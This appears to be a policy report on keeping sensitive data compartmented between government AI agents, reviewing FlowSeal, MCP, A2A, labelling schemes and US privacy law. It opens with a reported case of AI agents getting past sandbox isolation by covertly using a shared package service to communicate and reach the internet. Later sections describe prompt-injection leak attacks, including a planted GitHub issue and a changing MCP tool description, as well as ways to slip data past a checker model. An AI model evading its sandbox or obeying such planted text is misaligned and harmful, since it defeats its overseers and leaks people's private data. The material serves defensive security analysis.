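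The same paper discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents got around their isolation during internal training and evaluation, with some safeguards switched off. Each run had its own sandbox, but all the runs shared a service that supplied software packages. The agents wrote to that service to communicate between runs, and used it to make internet requests that their sandboxes blocked. No outside attacker directed them. A government platform could have the same weakness if its health and intelligence agents had separate tools and memory but installed software from one shared, writable store.

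### Letting a second model approve releases

Even with perfect labels, the battalion still needs declassification, because the depot must learn how many soldiers need each drug. Prudentia's designers left declassification out because they thought that whether a release is appropriate depends too much on the situation. Their system asks a person about each message instead. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) give most of these decisions to a second model.

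An agent can easily misjudge a disclosure, even without hidden instructions. In one attack, an outsider shares a page with a blank section for the agent to fill in, so revealing a diagnosis looks like ordinary teamwork. In another, the outsider lists true and false facts about a person and asks the agent to delete the errors. The agent writes nothing sensitive, but the entries it leaves show which facts are true. In a third, the outsider requests the details on a shared page and asks the agent to reply by email with only the word "completed".

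Their defence, FlowSeal, puts ordinary software between the agent and its tools. The software tracks which protected records the agent has read and intercepts every attempt to write or share. It allows messages to recipients the data's owner trusts and blocks messages to recipients on a banned list. For anyone else, it sends the protected records and the proposed text to a second model, which returns "safe" or "blocked". The second model never sees the conversation, so the outsider can't use the conversation to persuade it that a disclosure is harmless.

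The table compares FlowSeal with a strong earlier defence, a set of instructions that tells the agent to verify identity and obtain consent.

| Attack | Sensitive items leaked with the instructions | Sensitive items leaked with FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in a shared page | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Delete the false entries | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Split the request between email and a page | 43.8% | 2.2% |

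FlowSeal also completed 72.4% of harmless requests, compared with 44.7% for the instructions. In a small trial with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the deletion attack leaked 34.7% of sensitive items past another model-based defence and none past FlowSeal.

Those harmless requests were easier to handle than most of the battalion's messages because they didn't require any sensitive information. Shim and colleagues ran a more relevant test, in which an outsider had a legitimate need for protected records and the records' owner would consent if asked. FlowSeal disclosed only 32.7% of the items it should have, partly because its agent asked for consent less often. The other defences disclosed between 61% and 86%. An army that used FlowSeal this way would keep most secrets from outsiders, but its depot might not receive the drug totals.

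FlowSeal comes with a proof that no protected content can reach an unauthorised recipient unless the checker, a model, wrongly answers "safe". That exception covers most of the difficult decisions. Once the agent has read a protected record, FlowSeal labels everything the agent writes as protected, so every message to an unfamiliar recipient goes to the checker. The model's judgement then determines whether the message is sent.

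Both preventing leaks and completing harmless requests depend on the checker, as an experiment with it disabled shows. When the software treated every answer as "safe", leaks in the shared-page attack rose from 0.5% to 24.9%. When it treated every answer as "blocked", the agent completed none of the harmless requests. Leaks in that setting were still 1.3%, which the checker can't have caused. Either the model that scored the results made mistakes, or some information got out by a path the checker didn't cover.

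*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* points out that even a low error rate leaves errors for an attacker to look for. The deletion attack leaked something in 2.4% of runs against FlowSeal. If attempts were independent, an outsider who made 30 of them would have about a 52% chance (1 − 0.976³⁰) of succeeding at least once. An agency might accept that risk for stock levels, especially if it limited repeated requests, but accepting it for the plan would be reckless.

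A determined attacker might do better than these tests suggest. Shim and colleagues excluded prompt injection, so they didn't test whether an attacker could get the agent to write text containing instructions for the checker. They report that the checker's most common mistake is missing a paraphrase. They also suggest that an attacker could split one fact across several messages that each look harmless, but they didn't test this.

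The battalion's pill and kit orders could get past the checker in the same way without an attacker, because it judges each message separately.

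## Do today's agent protocols support compartments?

The label checks described so far mostly run inside one platform. When an agent uses a tool or another agent that somebody else runs, a label still works only if the message has a field for it and the receiving software checks it. That depends largely on two protocols, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data sources, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets agents from different makers hand tasks to one another. Both let a receiver check whether a caller may make a request, but neither has a standard field that limits where the data may go afterwards, so an agency can't get compartments from either protocol alone.

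### A drug order sent through MCP

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. The current version dates from 28 July 2026. In November 2026, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) announced a schedule of two releases a year, under which the next version is due on 30 March 2027. By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026), the project that maintains the standard.

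In an earlier example, the health agent ordered 40 courses of a malaria drug and explained in the comments box that Corporal Hughes and 39 others had a history of depression. Suppose the supply system offers its order form as an MCP tool.

1. The client, which is the part of the platform that handles MCP messages, asks the supply system's server for a list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description and an input schema, which lists the fields the tool accepts.
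2. The model chooses the order tool and fills in the fields.
3. The client sends the call to the server with an access token.
4. The server checks the token, places the order and returns a result, which the client adds to the agent's context.

The fields in this table come from the release post and two parts of the current Model Context Protocol specification, *Tools* (2026) and *Authorization* (2026).

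| Field | Content in this example | What it carries |
|---|---|---|
| `Authorization` header | A token that lets its holder place orders | Permission |
| `clientInfo` | "health-agent", version 1.0 | Identity, in the client's own words |
| `name`, repeated in the `Mcp-Name` header | "create_order" | The operation |
| `arguments` | The drug, the quantity and the comments about Hughes | Data going out |
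| `content` and `structuredContent` | An order number and a delivery date | Data coming back |

MCP's strictest rule on tokens is that each server must reject those meant for any other server, so a token for the clinic's records won't work at the supply depot. A token can also carry scopes, which are named permissions such as "files:read". But authorisation is optional, so a server that requires no token still complies with MCP.

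An agent's scopes on a server tend to accumulate over a long job. If the health agent's token covers new orders and the agent tries to cancel one, the server refuses and returns an error identifying the missing scope. The client is then supposed to request a token covering both its old scopes and the new one. Under information-flow control (IFC), by contrast, the agent's labels would get stricter as the job went on. An agency that wants need-to-know access would do better to issue a new, narrow token for each job.

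The token is also the only reliable evidence of who is calling, because a client can put any name in `clientInfo`. Servers name themselves in the same way, and *mcp types*, a Python reference page for Model Context Protocol, warns developers never to rely on those names for security.

Nothing in the call marks Hughes's diagnosis as medical. The supply server receives it as ordinary text and can store it, show it to a clerk or send it to another tool. MCP has strict rules about forwarding tokens but none about forwarding data. Results can carry an `audience` setting, but its only values in the specification's examples are "user" and "assistant", not the names of permitted readers.

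The most useful field for the battalion is probably the input schema. The supply office could define an order as a drug from a fixed list and a whole-number quantity, with no comments box, and have the server reject any field that isn't in the schema. This would work much like the format check in a cross-domain gateway. However, the battalion has the secret to protect, and it would have to rely on the supply office to remove the comments box.

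Since July, calls have also had to include the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can block a tool without reading the message body. A gateway that reads only headers would still miss what the agent wrote in the comments.

### What the NSA found

In May, the US National Security Agency published a review of MCP, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026). It cites the November 2025 version of the protocol, and the July revision has since changed some of what the review criticised. Four of the review's findings matter for compartments.

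**Optional authorisation.** The agency found that many MCP products leave out authentication entirely. Authorisation is still optional in the July version.

Clients and servers had no standard way to exchange information about role permissions when they connected, such as a rule that doctors may place orders but only depot staff may change them. The July version removed the opening exchange. It does let a server show each caller only the tools that the caller's token permits, which helps, but the server still receives no information about which compartments the agent belongs to.

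**Weak isolation between tasks.** Developers may reuse one server for several tasks without separating the data. The NSA's example is a weather tool later repurposed to handle information about people or assets at a location. The July version removed sessions from the protocol, so a server that needs to remember something between calls now gives the agent a handle, such as a basket number. The specification advises servers to check a caller's permission every time it presents a handle. If a server skips this check, an agent that finds another agent's handle in a message could use it to open that agent's work.

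A client connected to several servers can expose one server's data to another. Researchers demonstrated this by connecting a client to a trusted server for WhatsApp messages and to a malicious server. The malicious server's description of its own tool was harmless at installation, so a careful review then would have found nothing. After the server's second use, the description changed to include instructions that caused the client to hand over the user's messages.

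The messages in that demonstration crossed between two unconnected servers through the client they shared. Similarly, even if an agency secured its clinic and supply servers separately, their data could still mix whenever one agent used both.

### How private code could reach a public page

GitHub, a site where programmers store code, offers an MCP server that lets an agent work on a user's repositories, or project folders. In 2025, researchers showed how an attacker could use the server to publish private data. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, describes the attack.

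The attacker posts an issue, which is a public comment or request, on the victim's public repository. The issue praises the project and suggests reading all of the victim's repositories and adding a chapter about the victim to the README, the project's front page. Later, the victim asks an agent to deal with the open issues. The agent lists the issues and the victim's repositories, reads the README in each repository, including a private one, and writes what it found into the public README.

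The NSA blames the attack mainly on the user's blanket permission, which covered every repository, public and private. A token that covered only the public repository would have stopped this attack. But some jobs, such as using private code to help fix a public bug, need one token that allows both the private read and the public write. Each of the agent's calls was permitted, and the harm came from the order in which it made them.

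The NSA's main advice on separation is to align tools and models with data classification zones. Public tools would handle public data, while an agency would control and segregate access to any tool that handles sensitive information. The NSA also recommends running servers locally for private data and sending outgoing traffic through a filter that allows only listed addresses.

This is good advice, but the zones could easily be too large. The NSA lists national security information, controlled unclassified information and health records together as examples of sensitive information. If an agency put everything on that list in one zone, the battalion's health and logistics agents would share it. Giving each compartment its own zone would keep the two agents apart.

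The guidance also recommends logging every call with its exact parameters. Investigators would need that log after a leak, but its entry for the drug order would contain Hughes's diagnosis. This is another reason to keep a separate log store for each compartment.

### Why tool annotations are only hints

An MCP server can attach four yes-or-no annotations to each tool: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it reaches outside a closed set of systems. A client might use them to run a read-only tool without asking the user but request confirmation before a deletion.

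Under the specification, all four are hints, which clients should not trust unless they trust the server. A malicious server can label a file-deleting tool as read-only. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. The designers compromised by letting each client decide how much weight to give the hints. Even accurate hints have limited use, because the risk depends on the combination of tools. A tool that searches email is fairly safe alone, but much less safe if the agent can also use a tool that posts to the web.

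In a March blog post, the Model Context Protocol project acknowledged that annotations don't enforce anything, and that anyone who needs a guarantee should use network controls or sandboxing. It also found that clients made little use of annotations. No client let users filter tools by annotation. The closest feature in production was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had turned on.

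A more basic problem is that the four hints describe what a tool does, while a compartment depends on what the data is. Tools that read clinic appointments and the canteen rota could have identical annotations.

A proposal called SEP-1913 would add annotations to the data itself. (SEP stands for Specification Enhancement Proposal.) Its authors work at GitHub and OpenAI, and it grew out of problems those companies had when running MCP in their products. A summary on the page for Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862*, a related proposal, lists the main additions:

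- a mark for how sensitive a result is, and another for whether it is private
- a warning that a result may contain malicious activity
- attribution, which records where the data came from
- separate marks for each item in a mixed result, such as a page of search results
- marks on requests as well as results, so that a server can see what kind of data it is receiving.

The marks would also spread, because under the rules described in Model Context Protocol (2026), sensitivity can rise during a session but never fall, and attributions accumulate. This is a simple form of the label tracking in FIDES, and it would lead to label explosion for the same reason.

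SEP-1913 was a draft in March and was still listed as one in July, when the current version of the Model Context Protocol came out without it. It could therefore join the core specification no earlier than the version planned for March 2027. In April, the developer kapil8811 submitted an experimental Python kit for SEP-1913 (*added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*), with classes for passwords and for medical, personal and financial data.

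Those classes would suit the battalion better than a general sensitivity score. Hughes's record and the operation plan could both score "high", and a client couldn't tell from the score that they belong to different compartments. Under either scheme, the server supplies the marks, so a malicious or misconfigured server can supply wrong ones.

### Labels inside MCP messages

Without waiting for the proposal, Microsoft published a prototype in June 2026 that puts IFC labels into MCP's existing metadata field, `_meta`, which accepts extra information that the protocol doesn't define. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example in which an agent posts a message to a Teams channel. The call as a whole is labeled untrusted and public, while the message text is labeled trusted, with a list of two people who may read it. A label can therefore apply to one field and not to the rest of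 the call.

Servers can also publish a policy for each tool. In the example, the policy software looks up the channel's current members and compares them with the text's permitted readers. If every member is permitted, the message goes out. Otherwise, the software prompts the user and lists the people who would gain access.

But the example policy makes the same exception as some of the systems described earlier. If nothing untrusted has entered the agent's context, the agent can send the message no matter who is in the channel. To prevent oversharing, an agency would need to remove that exception, which is a single rule in the policy.

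Even then, the platform would block the whole drug order, because both the quantity and the comments come from medical records. The metadata can carry the labels, but the total of 40 still needs to be declassified.

Microsoft and GitHub have added optional labels to the GitHub server, which marks files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. In the attack above, the agent would have read an untrusted issue and then a private file, and the policy would have stopped it from writing to a public page. Work within only public repositories, or only private ones, could continue without interruption. The labels are defaults and can be wrong for a particular file, since a private repository may well contain text that somebody copied from an outside supplier.

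GitHub's command-line agent can check these labels if the user switches on an experimental feature, but the feature doesn't yet cover all of the GitHub server's tools, or any other server's. For other servers, Microsoft has released a gateway that adds labels from outside. Somebody has to define the structure of each tool's results, write a short program that works out their labels, and write or choose a policy, which would be slow for an agency with thousands of tools. Microsoft suggests a quicker method: infer labels from the annotations and assume that everything sent to a tool may appear in its results. But under the specification, clients shouldn't trust those annotations.

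Microsoft's description includes no measurements of the prototype, so the FIDES tests are still the best evidence for the approach. The labels also work only between programs that recognise them. An ordinary client ignores metadata keys it doesn't recognise, so Hughes's record would lose its protection when it reached the first such client. Microsoft plans to work with the MCP community on a common proposal.

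### Checking flows at a gateway

Ntousakis's own system, SAMOS, has an administrator or developer label each tool, to avoid labelling individual pieces of data. Each tool gets one label for the data it reads and another for the places it writes to, and each label is either high or low. All MCP traffic passes through a gateway that tracks the confidentiality of the session and blocks calls that break the rules. Further annotations can record whether a tool needs the network, the file system or other programs, so a policy could let confidential data reach a lower-rated tool only if that tool can't send it anywhere.

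In the GitHub attack, the agent starts by listing public issues, so SAMOS gives the session a low label. When the planted text leads the agent to a private repository, the gateway blocks the read. Bell and LaPadula's rules would block the attack later: they would let a session cleared for private files read them, but then stop it from writing to the public page. Blocking the read is safer, but it would also stop a programmer from having the agent compare a public bug report with private code.

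The attack also exposes a weakness in assigning labels to tools. GitHub's server uses the same tool to read public and private files, so no single label fits it. Ntousakis offers two remedies. The tool could report the confidentiality of what it read, which would mean labelling data again. Or the developer could split the tool into a public one and a private one, but this would complicate the server and rely on the agent's planner to choose correctly.

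The only evidence for SAMOS is this one case study, which gives no success rates or count of blocked legitimate tasks. SAMOS assumes that the tools behave as described. It has only two levels, so health records and supply orders would both be labeled high, and SAMOS as it stands couldn't separate the battalion's agents. It also starts a new session whenever a client connects to a server, but MCP no longer has its own sessions, so a gateway built for the July version would need another way to identify which calls share a context.

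Still, one advantage of a gateway for governments is that an agency can require all its agents to use it without asking the makers of hundreds of tools to change their code.

### One task in A2A

A2A reached version 1.0 in March 2026 and version 1.0.1 in May. AGNTCY is a project that builds open identity and messaging software for agents. Its *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* explains how permissions work in A2A. Suppose the logistics agent asks the health agent how many soldiers need an alternative to mefloquine.

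1. **Agent Card.** The logistics agent fetches the health agent's card, a file that lists its skills, the credentials it accepts and the scopes each skill requires. The health agent's operator can sign the card, so that readers can confirm which internet domain it came from.
2. **Message.** The logistics agent sends its question in a field called `parts`, with a message number and a `role` field that shows which side wrote it.
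3. **Task.** The health agent opens a task with its own number, a status and a history. An optional `contextId` groups it with related tasks.
4. **Result.** The health agent attaches its answer, ideally just the number 40, to the task as an artifact.

The health agent must check the caller's permission for every operation on a task. If the logistics agent asks for a list of tasks, it should see only those it may open, and a refusal shouldn't reveal whether a hidden task exists. This is a better starting point than MCP's optional authorisation. But each agent's operator decides what the permissions mean, so two agents could treat the same scope differently.

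Neither the message nor the task has a field that names the skill the caller wants. A request for the total and a request for the 40 names differ only in the free text in `parts`. AGNTCY points out that software placed between the agents therefore has no name to base a rule on. It would have to interpret the text, which is difficult. An MCP request at least includes the tool's name.

An A2A agent can pause a task when it needs authority it doesn't have, such as a token or a person's approval for a destructive action. If another agent gave it the task, that agent can pause too, and so on up the chain until the request reaches somebody who can decide. But A2A doesn't define what the approval covers, how long it lasts or how to cancel it. The working draft of the specification adds that agents must not assume one approval covers later messages in the same task.

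The pause probably wouldn't protect Hughes. The health agent is already authorized to read his record, so it could include the diagnosis in its answer without needing further permission.

### Proposals for stronger protection in A2A

Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025), in *Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol*, suggested seven protections for sensitive data. Several concern payments, such as support for European payment rules and a single approval for a series of purchases. The others would be more useful to the battalion:

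- tokens for sensitive operations that expire after 30 seconds to five minutes
- narrower scopes, such as access to the free dates in a calendar but not to the appointments
- a consent field that states the type of data, the purpose and the recipient
- direct transfer of sensitive data from its owner to the service that needs it, without passing through an agent.

The consent field comes closest to limiting onward sharing, because it would name the data's recipient. But it covers only the next recipient, and the proposal has no mechanism to stop that recipient from passing the data on. It also relies on a user being available to answer, and neither Hughes nor his doctor would be watching when the agent placed the order.

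The proposal has had very little testing. Louck and colleagues instructed one agent to keep a secret and another to extract it, and the second succeeded without advanced methods. They report no success rate, and they didn't repeat the test with any of the seven protections in place. The experiment shows that instructions alone can fail, which is hardly in doubt, but it doesn't show how well the protections would work. Direct transfer needs the least evidence because an agent can't reveal information it never receives.

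AGNTCY works on identity instead. It gives each agent a badge, a signed credential containing the agent's description or its Agent Card. Another organisation can verify the badge without having dealt with the agent before. A valid badge proves who published the agent, but an agency must still decide whether to trust the publisher. Administrators can also write rules that allow an agent to use a particular tool, deny it, or require a person's approval. The software checks these at every call, so a change can take effect at once.

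These rules apply to the agent, not the task, so if the health agent may use the order tool, it may use it for any job. AGNTCY wants to add short-lived approvals that each cover one task and specify the action and target. It also proposes that callers declare which skill they want, which could only narrow what they may do. AGNTCY's post describes both as unfinished. If implemented, they would give agents something like need to know. They would not control what information an action carries, so an approved order could still contain Hughes's diagnosis.

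### What government markings have that the protocols lack

Governments already have machine-readable labels with fields for onward sharing. The US intelligence community's Information Security Markings label a document and each of its portions with attributes that include the classification level, the compartments, any special access programme, the countries that may receive the text, and dissemination controls. One of those controls, originator control, has no equivalent in MCP or A2A.

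NATO covers labelling in two standards. One of them, STANAG 4774, defines the label itself, which names the security policy it follows, a classification and a list of categories. A category can be restrictive, so that a reader needs every value listed, or permissive, so that one is enough. Both types match joins that IFC uses. Restrictive categories combine by union, as compartments do, and permissive ones combine by intersection, as reader lists do. For example, if one document is releasable to Norway and Poland and another to Poland and Canada, a summary of both is releasable only to Poland.

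STANAG 4778 defines how to bind a label to the data it describes. The binding can include a digital signature, so that a recipient can detect a change to either the data or the label. MCP relies on encrypting the connection, which protects a message in transit but leaves no proof afterwards that the label is unchanged. The NSA suggests adding signatures to MCP messages for this reason.

An agency could put a NATO or US label in either protocol's metadata field today, because both fields accept custom content. This seems more sensible than inventing new labels for agents, since the agency's gateways and document systems may already support the existing ones. The agency would need its own clients or gateways to check the labels.

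Labeling is harder when a model writes something new, such as a summary. A signature binds a label to one exact piece of data, so the source's signature doesn't cover the summary. The platform has to compute a label for the summary and sign the result. Government marking rules make the official who writes a document responsible for labeling it, but neither protocol assigns that responsibility to anyone.

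| What compartments need | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of who is asking | Access tokens, but authorisation is optional | Credentials of the kinds listed on the Agent Card, and optional signatures on cards |
| Admission to a named body of information | Scopes, which each server defines | Scopes for each skill, which each agent enforces in its own way |
| Need to know for one task | Nothing standard | A pause for approval, without a standard for what the approval covers |
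| A fixed format for requests | Input schemas | Nothing standard, since requests are free-form |
| Labels on data | Nothing standard; SEP-1913 is a draft and Microsoft's labels are experimental | Nothing standard, though an extension could carry them |
| Labels on whatever an agent derives from data | Nothing standard; a client or gateway must compute them | Nothing standard |
| A label bound to its data | Nothing standard | Nothing standard; signatures cover only Agent Cards |
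| Limits on onward sharing | None | None |

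## When should information cross between government functions, and who decides?

Labels and gateways can enforce a decision about who receives what information, but an official still has to make that decision. Keeping information separate also carries risks, because people can die when it isn't shared.

### The case for sharing

The best-known argument for sharing comes from the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001. In January 2000, the National Security Agency had information that would have helped identify Nawaf al Hazmi, a future hijacker. The agency did not distribute it, and nobody asked for it. In other cases, agencies sent information only through a compartmented channel, or rules prevented them from sharing it when someone asked.

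The Commission criticised the need-to-know rule for assuming that officials can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. It also criticised the incentives, because officials risked criminal, civil or internal penalties for sharing too much but none for sharing too little.

Suppose five soldiers in the battalion's advance party report the same unusual symptoms. The health agent records five clinic visits. An intelligence officer who knew this might suspect that someone had poisoned the water, but the officer has no reason to ask about clinic visits, and the health agent has no reason to report them.

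The Commission proposed that agencies separate the information in a report from its sources and methods as soon as they write the report, and circulate the most shareable version that is still meaningful. A reader who needed more detail could ask for it, and the network would grant or refuse the request under set rules and keep an audit trail. In the example, the health agent could send the planners a weekly count of unusual illnesses at each location, without names.

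Agents strengthen this argument in one way, because they can search hundreds of databases for a connection that no analyst would have time to look for. But the same kind of search could combine orders for pills and warm clothing into a short list of destinations.

The Trump administration argues for sharing mostly as a way to save money. The White House's *Executive Order 14243* (2025), signed in March, aims to reduce duplication and detect overpayments and fraud. It directs agency heads to give designated officials "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records for this work, as far as the law allows, and to authorise sharing and consolidation within and between agencies. Agency heads had 30 days to rescind or modify guidance that hindered sharing. The order also calls for "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal money. The U.S. House of Representatives'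 *H.R. 6749* (2025), a bill introduced in December, would write the order into law.

The order responds to a real problem, since a benefits office that can't see death records may keep paying people who have died. But it lacks the safeguards that the 9/11 Commission attached to sharing. It requires no audit trail and sets no rules for when an official who has seen one record may ask for more. It allows access only to find waste, fraud and abuse, but that purpose is broad enough to give an agent looking for duplicate drug orders a reason to read both the battalion's clinic records and its supply orders.

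### The case for separation

People give the government information for a particular purpose, and may stop giving it if officials use it for another. Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes, used to tell applicants that their information would not be used for immigration enforcement. EPI's *HHS shares personal information on Medicaid recipients with immigration enforcement agency* warns that reversing this policy may make immigrants and their citizen relatives less likely to seek health care. This effect is predicted rather than measured, but it is plausible for the same reason that soldiers might hide symptoms from an army doctor who reports to security staff.

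Another danger is that officials can misuse access granted for one job to do another. An official allowed to search tax, benefit and health records for fraud can also use them to find a political opponent, and the permission check will be the same for both searches. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) argues that the order on information silos goes against good data security practice and helps deportation efforts at the expense of privacy.

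Pooling data also increases the loss from a single breach. A thief who gets into a clinic system learns who is ill, and one who gets into a combined system may also learn where those people live, what they earn and when they will be away from home.

Sharing is also harder to undo than withholding, because an agency may never find every copy of a record it has sent. Agencies therefore have good reason to start with the smallest disclosure that might be enough, except where a delay could lead to deaths, as it did in the Commission's examples.

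### What the law limits

The US Privacy Act of 1974 forbids agencies to disclose a person's records without written consent unless an exception applies. One exception covers employees of the same agency who need the record for their duties. Others cover law enforcement requests and "routine uses". An agency announces its routine uses in a public notice, and they must be compatible with its reason for collecting the data. Agencies can therefore widen what they share by rewriting their notices, and the silo order requires them to review those notices.

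In 1988, Congress added rules on computer matching, which mainly cover automated comparisons of records to check who qualifies for a federal benefit or to recover payments. The agencies must sign a written agreement that states the purpose, the legal authority and the records they will compare. A data integrity board at each agency must approve the agreement. Before an agency cuts someone's benefits because of a match, it must normally verify the result and give the person a chance to contest it. Congress exempted some matching for law enforcement and tax purposes.

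These rules suit a planned project better than an agent. An agent checking a benefit claim might query three systems within a minute because its model classified them as relevant, and nobody would have drafted an agreement beforehand. A court might not treat a single check as a matching programme, but thousands of checks could have much the same effect as one. An agency could avoid the problem by listing in advance which systems an agent may combine information from.

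HIPAA, the US health privacy law, adds protection for health data. It applies to insurers and most providers and generally limits disclosures to the minimum necessary. But one exception lets military commanders obtain information about their troops when a mission requires it, so the law may protect Corporal Hughes less than a civilian patient. Another exception covers law enforcement. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) held that both HIPAA's rules and the Privacy Act permit disclosures for immigration enforcement, and noted that the Privacy Act protects only citizens and permanent residents.

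European law puts more weight on the original purpose. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not later process it in ways incompatible with those purposes. Compatibility depends on factors such as how closely the new use relates to the old one, how sensitive the data is and how the new use could affect the person. Britain kept this principle after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lists some purposes that automatically count as compatible, including detecting crime and collecting tax.

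Under purpose limitation, restrictions set when data is collected also bind anyone who later receives it. Much of US privacy law instead regulates disclosure. This difference matters less when a government is determined to share data, because legislatures in both systems can authorise new uses.

### Medicaid records and immigration enforcement

A dispute over Medicaid data shows how a carefully limited release can go wrong. In July 2025, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) agreed to share data with ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part the PI* (2025), ICE mainly wanted current addresses, but CMS seemed to have given it access to everything about every Medicaid patient, including citizens. Judge Vince Chhabria did not consider such sharing categorically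 unlawful, but he required the agencies to explain why they had abandoned their earlier policy.

In December, Chhabria accepted their explanation for sharing basic data and blocked the rest. For the 22 states that had sued, CMS could give ICE only the citizenship and immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number of people living in the country unlawfully. If CMS could not separate those details from information ICE was not entitled to have, it had to send nothing. This list of permitted details is much like the fixed form that a cross-domain gateway checks.

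CMS broke the order almost at once. On 7 January 2026, it sent ICE a file on millions of people, many of them in the country legally, and ICE passed the data to Palantir, according to court filings described in NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026). Chhabria paused the sharing in late May. CMS then sent ICE the same file again by mistake, while trying to share data from states outside the lawsuit. ICE deleted it, but a wider search the next day found that about six users still had copies from January. An ICE official acknowledged that the agency could not be sure of finding every version. Palantir told NPR that it had purged the data.

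Nothing in these filings suggests that an AI agent was involved, but an agent could easily make the same mistake. A check that a file has only the permitted columns doesn't confirm that every row describes someone whose data CMS may share, unless it also tests each person's immigration status against up-to-date records.

On 3 September, Chhabria ruled that ICE may not have the Medicaid data of immigrants with valid visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. He told the two sides to agree on how the injunction should treat other people lawfully but temporarily in the country. The December limits therefore remained in force, though it is unclear whether he had lifted the pause from May. By contrast, a New York judge let a separate plan to share aid recipients' data go ahead because the nonprofits challenging it had not shown irreparable harm, according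 to Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*.

### Advice from six cyber agencies

CISA (2026), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, reports that it and five other cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand released joint guidance on AI agents on 1 May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data.

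The guidance lists poor segmentation between agents' environments as a risk, because an attacker who compromises one can move into the others. In its example, a company connects a scheduling tool to a customer support agent without properly reviewing the tool's access. An attacker who takes over the tool gets into the support agent's account functions, then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend using separate agents for different functions, strictly controlling handoffs between them, and logging every exchange between agents.

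The battalion's health agent would fail the test of handling only non-sensitive tasks, as would many of the complaints agents that NHS trusts may build.

Military practice contrasts even more sharply with the guidance. On the day CISA announced the guidance, the Pentagon announced agreements to put eight companies' AI on classified networks. The National Security Agency, one of the guidance's six authors, is part of the Defense Department. The guidance acknowledges that agents increasingly support "mission-critical capabilities" in defence, but does not explain how this fits with its advice, and no official explanation appears to be public.

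There are ways to reconcile the two. The agreements cover AI models in general, and asking a model to summarise a report is less risky than letting an agent act alone. But the Pentagon does plan to field agents for targeting. A classified network also keeps out many attackers, but it doesn't stop an agent from telling a colleague too much. The guidance recommends caution only until security practices and standards mature, so officials may believe their own safeguards are already good enough, though they have not published evidence for this.

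Australia's own standard for government AI agents is less restrictive. The Digital Transformation Agency, which sets technical standards for Australian agencies, asks for controls on data flows, limits on what AI agents remember and defined points for approval. It suggests that AI agents could run autonomously while people watch and step in if needed. That is reasonable for reversible actions, such as making a wrong booking, but it is a weak safeguard against leaks because the recipient already has the data by the time a person steps in.

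### Five answers to one request

Suppose the logistics agent asks the health agent how many malaria doses to ship. As before, 560 of the 600 soldiers can take mefloquine and 40, including Hughes, need another drug. The health agent could answer in five ways.

| Answer | What the logistics agent learns | Who could authorise it | What the log must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Nothing about the soldiers, if the agent treats all such requests alike | The medical officer, through a standing rule | The request, the rule and where the requester can appeal |
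| Yes or no | Whether a proposed shipment is large enough | The medical officer, once for each type of question | The question, the answer and the number of similar questions so far |
| Fixed-format extract | 560 courses of mefloquine and 40 of the other drug | The medical officer and a security officer for the operation, once for the form | The version of the form, the values and the recipient |
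| Reviewed summary | Whatever the reviewer leaves in | A named medical officer, every time | The draft, the final text, the reviewer and the time spent |
| Open the record | Hughes's diagnosis and everything else in the file | Nobody, for this request | Any attempt to open it, and who was told |

A refusal protects Hughes's privacy but could endanger his health. If the depot assumes that everyone can take mefloquine, 40 soldiers will arrive without a suitable drug. The depot could send 600 courses of each drug without learning anything, but half the shipment would go to waste.

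A yes-or-no answer works well if the depot starts from a sensible estimate. Suppose it normally sends enough of the alternative drug for 10% of a unit. It can ask whether 600 courses of mefloquine and 60 of the alternative will be enough, and the health agent can answer yes. The army ships 60 spare courses and reveals very little. But the depot must not be able to keep asking, because the number of soldiers who need the alternative is between 0 and 600, and ten well-chosen questions are enough to find it exactly, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

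The fixed-format extract wastes no drugs and is probably the best choice for routine orders. It is less safe for small units, because a total of one in a team of eight nearly identifies the patient. Changes in the total can also reveal who is being treated. If Hughes transfers out and the next order falls from 40 courses to 39, a clerk who knows about the transfer can guess that the missing course was Hughes's. Rounding totals up to the next multiple of 20 would keep that order at 40 and leave at most 19 spare courses in any order.

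A medical officer and a security officer must both approve the form because they know about different dangers. The medical officer can judge whether the totals expose a patient, but may not know that a drug order and a clothing order together point to a destination. The security officer may know that but know nothing about mefloquine.

A reviewed summary makes sense when the problem doesn't fit on a form. If the supplier runs out of the alternative drug, the depot may need to know whether a substitute is acceptable and how soon the soldiers need it. A medical officer can answer both questions without mentioning depression. The log has to include the text for later checks, so it should be stored with the medical records, not the supply files.

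Opening the record would give the depot far more information than it needs. A doctor treating Hughes abroad might have a good clinical reason to see the file, but that would be a separate request. The log for such access should record the legal basis, the files opened and when the permission ends.

Agents should not make any of these decisions. The joint guidance likewise recommends that designers or operators decide when an action needs human approval. A second model could help sort unusual requests, but it would be a poor final authority on releasing serious secrets, because errors remained in tests where a model approved releases.

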